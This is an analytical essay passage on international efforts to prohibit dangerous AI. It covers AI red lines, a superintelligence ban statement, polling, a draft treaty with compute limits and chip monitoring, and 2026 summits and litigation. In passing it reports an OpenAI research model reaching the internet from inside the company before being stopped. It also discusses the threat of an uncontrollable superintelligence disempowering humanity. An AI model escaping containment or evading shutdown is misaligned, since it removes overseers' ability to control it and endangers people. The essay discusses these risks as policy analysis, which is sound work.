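The organisers point out that AI companies have already begun to put red lines into practice, and quote a rule from OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can use tools to find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

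This is a capability threshold and not a red line, because OpenAI may continue once its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also wrote the definition, runs the tests and decides when the halt ends.

An international version would take those decisions away from the company. Negotiators would have to agree how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be, or American and Chinese laboratories could interpret the same rule differently. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models, which companies guard closely, and a regulator would order the halt. The rule would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so the company would lose its best excuse for ignoring it.

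The hardest question would be whether the halt could ever end. If the ability is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, no safeguard would be enough for development to resume. That would also hurt defenders, because a model that can find unknown flaws can help them repair those flaws.

The campaign's example on cyberattacks mostly avoids this drawback by banning less. It would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. A company could therefore build such a model and keep it secured without crossing the line, although OpenAI's rule would have required it to stop. A treaty written this way would apply to every developer but be more permissive than OpenAI's existing promise.

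### The argument over the missing lines

Some press coverage criticised how much the call left open. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* pointed out that the organisers had left the details to governments, and that agreeing on them was the hard part. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* was friendlier but also expected an "uphill battle".

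Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is himself very worried about AI, criticized the call after reading through its website and finding no red line. Without one, he thought, the call amounted to asking governments to govern AI well.

The examples did not change his mind. He thought a red line should be a clear point that triggers drastic action when crossed. But people already used AI for mass surveillance and to impersonate humans, existing models arguably gave some help with weapons, and the ability to self-replicate was improving gradually with no obvious place to stop. He invented three red lines, including bans on AI that threatens many jobs and on AI that communicates anything inaccurate. He considered all three terrible policies but found nothing in the campaign's definition that would exclude them. He also worried that the signatories had agreed to very different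 things and would quarrel when somebody wrote the lines down.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and was one of the campaign's two lead organisers, replied that the vagueness was deliberate. Even the core team had been unsure how to word particular lines. He thought some of the wordings would have done more harm than good, and that including a specific line in the call would probably have made it fail. He wanted diplomats to negotiate the lines and a technical body to define them precisely and update them as the science changed.

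He also denied that a limit has to fall at a natural boundary. Nuclear and aviation regulators accept roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and he did not mind if the figure was ten times higher or lower, as long as there was one. For AI, he suggested forbidding the release of any system that an expert panel, chosen by an international institution, judged to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone.

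Segerie is right that an arbitrary limit can be useful, but his proposal has the same problem as Simeon Campos's numerical limits for company policies. Nobody can yet reliably estimate such probabilities for a frontier model, and a treaty would not make that possible.

I think Habryka's criticism of the text is correct in that a government could not comply with or violate the call as written. Segerie conceded that negotiating the red lines might be painful. The organisers have since added examples on children's safety and mass persuasion and made the one on cyberattacks more specific, but still do not endorse any of the examples.

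### How much official support the campaign had

The organisers write that Li Qiang, China's premier, Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis have all "voiced support for binding international guardrails on AI". Francis did ask for a binding treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace in 2024, although he died five months before the campaign began. Li's best-known proposal, made in Shanghai in July 2025, was for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Vance's Paris speech warned foreign governments about restricting American companies, which suggests that he opposes such guardrails.

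The campaign also cites the Seoul commitments as evidence that companies accept red lines, but the commitments allow a company to proceed once it judges a risk "adequately mitigated". In 2021, UNESCO's members endorsed a prohibition on using AI for mass surveillance in a non-binding recommendation.

The strongest precedent is the November 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It concerns a real prohibition, and the two countries that matter most agreed to it. But it is only a statement, and Gizmodo questioned whether the Trump administration still stood by it.

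### What governments did in 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but its organisers' own plan would only have started negotiations by then. They hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement in which willing governments launched negotiations on a treaty.

Supporters of the Global Call hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration there, but it contained no prohibitions.

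In June the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States but not China, met at Évian in France. Tanner and colleagues describe how the leaders promised coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, one of the campaign's examples. Their other discussions of AI were mainly about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents.

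The next opportunity was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states took part, though the United States sent only working-level officials. The organisers had wanted the dialogue to produce a list of red lines and the UN's scientific panel to publish a paper on them. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The panel's planned papers are about the environment, child safety and how well governance tools work.

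In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This may be why a list of prohibitions was unlikely. The dialogue will meet again in May 2027, and the UN has not yet authorised any later meetings.

Governments moved faster after the summer's hacking incidents. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The official list at launch had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later, while the appeal was still open to new signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

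The leaders called for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This was the closest governments came to the campaign's plan, but the leaders did not say what states could prohibit once they met.

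In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, welcomed that week's talk of coordination at the UN but thought the situation required practical solutions. His colleague Mark Brakel wanted immediate pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as the title of *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026) shows.

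On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined this time, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits the signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing non-sensitive findings and sharing information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training.

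That promise resembles the campaign's example about systems that nobody can switch off. The companies promised to include an off switch, but nobody agreed to ban models that lack one. The companies also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so this promise will be stronger in countries with demanding standards. The declaration includes no penalties.

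Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). If they take the full year, they will finish almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

The talks between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping may have mattered more than any of these meetings. After a summit in September, the two countries planned a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Catherine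 Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would be a red line on a use of AI accepted by both major powers. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

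| Event in 2026 | Did it prohibit anything? | Did it bind anyone? | Were the US and China included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit, February | No | No | Both endorsed the declaration |
| UN dialogue, Geneva, July | No | No | Both took part |
| Call for Control, September | No | No | Neither signed |
| Paris Declaration, November | No | No, the promises carry no penalties | Neither signed |
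| Guterres's request, November | No | No | He addressed all UN members |
| Trump–Xi talks, November | Perhaps military decisions without humans, on the American account | No written text | Both |

The United States and China are also gathering partners separately. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The campaign calls for national regulators to license advanced systems, but Trump's executive order in June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The order instead set up a voluntary arrangement for the American government to see frontier models before release.

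## The Superintelligence Statement and the case for a ban on development

The Global Call for AI Red Lines left diplomats to choose the red lines. A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute proposed a specific one. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support for going ahead. The institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and notes that many leading companies aim to build it in the coming decade.

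Because the ban covers development, a company could not build a superintelligence even if it promised to keep the system in a laboratory. Companies could still make and sell less capable AI. The Superintelligence Statement does not specify who would enforce the ban, how to recognise a superintelligence, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

### From a six-month pause to an open-ended ban

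The institute had made a more immediate request in March 2023, in the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

| | Letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Training any system more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | Until scientists broadly agree and the public consents |
| Burden of proof | Developers should make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the pause could end before they did | Nobody may build it until scientists agree that it will be safe and controllable |
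| Who must act | AI companies at once, or governments if the companies did not | Not stated, though a prohibition implies governments |

No leading company paused. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that people had since used the pause letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI. He had declined to sign that letter but signed the new statement, which he read narrowly as a rule against any action with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under present conditions. On that reading, ordinary AI development could continue.

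The wording had a close precedent. In Rome on 12 September 2025, a roundtable of technologists and scholars of many faiths published *Fraternity in the age of AI*, subtitled *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025). They asked that superintelligence not be developed until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "clear and broad public consent". They also asked for a binding treaty and an oversight body with enforcement powers, neither of which appears in the Future of Life Institute's statement. The group addressed the appeal to Pope Leo XIV, but Charbel-Raphaël Segerie called it a letter from the Vatican when he quoted the first condition that autumn while defending the Global Call.

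### Who signed, and who stayed out

The signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The AI researchers who signed included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

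More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, and almost 65,000 by the time the institute sent its next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute gives a total of 134,015 elsewhere on its site. Depending on which count is right, the number of signatures either levelled off after a few weeks or roughly doubled.

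No top executive of the major companies racing to build superintelligence signed the Superintelligence Statement, according to Particle News' *Hundreds sign cross-spectrum call to prohibit superintelligent AI development*. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The earlier statement committed them to no specific action, whereas the new one called for a ban on developing something that several of their companies had announced as a goal. Some of their employees did sign the new statement, including Leo Gao of OpenAI.

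The signatories disagreed about what they were asking for. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". A reliable way to control superintelligence would remove Russell's objection, but Moore might still object.

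### What Americans told pollsters

The Future of Life Institute published an opinion poll alongside the statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents also read that many researchers thought such systems might follow within months or weeks of expert-level AI, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

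When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30% of respondents said it never should be. About 34% would allow it only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, and these two groups make up the 64% that the institute publicised. Another 16% would let development go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the rest were ambivalent or unsure.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, even people with no opinion and people content to leave the matter to business. The 64% figure is a much fairer summary.

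In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute also reported that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. But respondents could support several approaches at once, including contradictory ones. People who worked in AI liked heavy regulation best, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development.

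A poll that makes people choose is more informative. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for oversight of AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to pick between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* reports that they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Independent pollsters have found similar unease, though they asked about AI in general. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the speed about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a threat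 to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most Americans would probably accept a ban if the alternative were no rules, but it does not seem to be their first choice.

### Why stop before anyone builds it

A ban on a use of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, assumes that the owner controls the system and can choose not to use it that way. People who want to ban superintelligence fear that its owner would not be in control.

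Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than from instructions that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to know how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation, or confidently predict before training what it will be able to do.

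Responsible scaling policies rely on testing a model once it exists, which works only if people can recover from a bad result. A superintelligence that escaped control might permanently disempower humanity, leaving no chance to learn from the failure. Even a weaker system, once built, would require governments to control how people ran it as well as how they trained it. If it was good at AI research, it might also find ways to build its successors with less hardware. Scher and colleagues therefore want to halt development before anyone trains such systems.

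OpenAI's pause in September 2026 modestly supports this view, because the research model reached the internet while it was still inside the company. But the model was much weaker than a superintelligence, and OpenAI stopped it.

How much caution this justifies depends on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They argue that no other industry would accept such odds. These estimates are opinions, not measurements, but even a 1% risk would be intolerable in a power station. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, however, has little reason to support a ban.

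Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected to the phrase "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue under that condition. Scientists learn to control advanced systems partly by building and studying them. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said never to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But then somebody has to decide what level is acceptable, a question companies avoided in their own policies.

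### A ban without a test for superintelligence

There is no agreed test for superintelligence. The institute's launch release defined it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the statement's "essentially all". Segerie, though he supports red lines, considered the concept very blurry and thought companies might reach superintelligence so gradually that nobody would notice.

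Tegmark replied to this kind of criticism that people were right to want child labour banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement. Tegmark's example justifies signing a short statement, but it doesn't show how a ban on superintelligence could be enforced. An inspector can find out how old a child is, but has no equivalent way to tell whether a half-trained model will become superintelligent.

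Scher and colleagues wrote a draft treaty that mostly avoids the question. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test. Under the draft, governments would instead assume that anyone who trains a model beyond certain limits without permission is trying to build one. Inspectors would only have to count the arithmetic operations used in training, known as FLOP:

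- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal.
- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³ operations.
- Any training above 10²² operations needs advance permission. The developer must hand over its code and data for review and use only approved techniques, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.
- Smaller training runs need no permission.

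These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's existing AI chips, track new ones, and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At standard 16-bit precision they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the limit for new models. They could pass the lower limit for retraining an existing model in about ten weeks, so the draft is weaker against somebody improving a powerful model they already have.

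Better algorithms would also erode the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a legal training run four years from now could produce a model that would now take 81 times as much computation. They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, and check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

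The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body could tighten the rules in an emergency, but its changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. The halt might last for decades. Suggested conditions for ending it include a long record of success in alignment research and an established consensus on methods for controlling superintelligence. These make the statement's first condition more specific, but the public's consent is not among them.

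### Power, rivals and lost benefits

Ball argued that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a global organisation with enormous power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people could first establish that they cared about the problem and then look for a good policy. He also asked why the organisation Ball described would be worse than doing nothing. Simeon Campos pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power to that degree.

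In a version of their paper for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues accepted that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They thought the alternative was worse, since a company that built a superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history, though only if the company could control it, which they doubt. Their draft would not create the unchecked world authority that Ball feared, because the United States or China could block its decisions, but every other country would have to follow rules it had no vote on.

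Another objection is that rivals would cheat or refuse to join. Scher and colleagues largely agree that a partial ban would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries would work for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want every country to join, under pressure from sanctions if necessary. Projects would be hard to hide as long as frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Open defiance is a bigger problem, because a country that kept its chips could start training quickly. The draft allows members to go beyond sanctions to disrupt such a project.

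A ban would also delay any good superintelligence might do. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67% thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it. The statement's supporters reply that people can get most of these benefits from AI tools built for particular problems. The draft treaty also allows exemptions for medical technology and self-driving cars, but Scher and colleagues concede that the world would still give up some useful abilities.

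Mowshowitz argued that the loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable ban would have few downsides until then. This is true of the ban as he reads it, but nobody has explained how to tell when a company is about to build superintelligence. The draft treaty sets a limit that inspectors could check, but it would stop frontier training immediately. The statement's supporters have not settled which of the two bans they want.

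### The slowdown calls and the lawsuit of 2026

Ortutay and Sanders reported that by October 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown to give regulation time to catch up. This was a change from the previous autumn, when the chief executives had not signed the statement. It fits with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause alone, since no company would fall behind the others if governments slowed them all. But a slowdown is weaker than a prohibition, because companies could still build superintelligence later.

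President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared China would gain an advantage, although he discussed joint guardrails with Xi Jinping in November. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. Just before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in a study opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

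On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which the government would not do. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs don't need a treaty or a new law, but an order against five American companies would leave their Chinese competitors free to continue.
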